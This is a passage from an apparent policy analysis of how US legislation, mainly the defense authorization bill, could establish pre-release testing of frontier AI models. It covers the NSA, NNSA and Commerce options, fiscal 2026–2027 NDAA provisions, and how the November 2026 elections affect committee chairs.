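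The NSA fits most easily. It belongs to the Defense Department, and in recent years Congress has attached the annual intelligence bill to the NDAA. The fiscal 2025 act had few AI measures, but one established the AI Security Center within the NSA, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). The next year's act required the center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign theft and sabotage, Lawfare reports. Congress gave the NSA these duties while the Commerce center still had no statute.

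NNSA is also a good fit, because the Armed Services Committees authorize its nuclear weapons work. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill includes about $41 billion for the Energy Department. A program to test AI models for nuclear risks would fit well with NNSA's weapons work. S. 2938's broader program, which also covers labor markets and civil liberties, would fit poorly and would probably need the Senate Commerce Committee's agreement.

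Commerce programs can still be included in the defense bill when the relevant leaders agree. The fiscal 2021 act included a law that directed NIST to develop its AI risk-management framework, and the fiscal 2025 act authorized up to $500 million for Commerce's regional technology hubs. The center was left out in 2024 partly because a leader of the committee that oversees it objected, so its subject matter was not the only obstacle.

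A new regulator would be the hardest option to get through Congress. In 2025 lawmakers left a ban on state AI laws out of the final bill even though Trump supported it, according to MeriTalk. Members of both parties had objected to the ban, and a new agency with power over frontier models would probably meet at least as much resistance. Negotiators also need to finish the bill on time, which gives them a reason to drop anything that could delay it.

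### AI testing in the fiscal 2027 bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill in June 2026 after 14 hours of debate (Washington Examiner, *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

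Both versions deal mainly with the military's own use of AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) highlights provisions in the committee drafts on autonomous weapons, AI purchases and foreign adversaries' abilities. The Senate committee's summary also lists security standards for AI agents across the Defense Department and a legal review process for autonomous weapons and AI capabilities, with testing requirements and a central place to report incidents. Neither list includes a program to test companies' models before public release.

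The fiscal 2026 act had already ordered the Pentagon to build up its testing, again for its own purposes. A team must write a standard method for assessing the department's AI models by June 2027 and apply it by January 2028 to major systems, defined as those with at least 500 users in the department each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that this threshold could leave out the most powerful models if few people use them. The deadlines are also far too slow for pre-deployment testing.

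The act also created a steering committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, including how to evaluate it. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. It was due to be set up by April 1, but as of June 30 there was no public sign that it had met. Its report is due on January 31, 2027. If the report appears, the Armed Services Committees could use it to propose a larger testing role in the fiscal 2028 bill.

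Some senators want to extend defense oversight to models already in use. A bipartisan bill from October would have the Secretary of Defense set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon has more leverage over those companies than NIST does because it is a large customer, but it would have no such leverage over a developer that did not want its business.

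### What the November 2026 elections change

The elections will not change any committee chair until the new Congress meets in January 2027. The majority party in each chamber then fills every chair. If a chamber's majority changes, each new chair is usually the committee's top member from the former minority party, provided that member returns.

| Committee | Chair in the outgoing Congress | Top Democrat in the outgoing Congress | Main interest for AI testing |
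|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | Ted Cruz | Maria Cantwell | The Commerce center; S. 2938 |
| House Energy and Commerce | Brett Guthrie | Frank Pallone | The FRONTIER Act |
| Senate Armed Services | Roger Wicker | Jack Reed | The defense bill; NSA and NNSA |
| House Armed Services | Mike Rogers | Adam Smith | The defense bill; NSA and NNSA |

A new chair would make the most difference at Senate Commerce. Cantwell has sponsored two bills to put the center into law and supports a federal role in testing, while Cruz helped keep the first bill out of the defense bill. A new chair would matter less at House Science because both parties there voted for the center.

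Some changes will come whichever party is in charge. Rogers has led his party on House Armed Services for three terms, the limit under House Republican rules, so he would need a waiver to continue. Durbin is retiring, so the laboratories will lose an advocate in the Senate. Gary Peters of Michigan, the top Democrat on Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, is also leaving. His committee would have a strong claim to jurisdiction over a bill creating a new department.

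Sponsors will also have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by January, which gives them a chance to seek a different committee. If Hawley and Blumenthal split the Energy testing program from the rules for developers, the program might go to Energy and Natural Resources. But they would then have two bills to pass, as the House sponsors do, and the testing program could become law without the requirement that developers take part.
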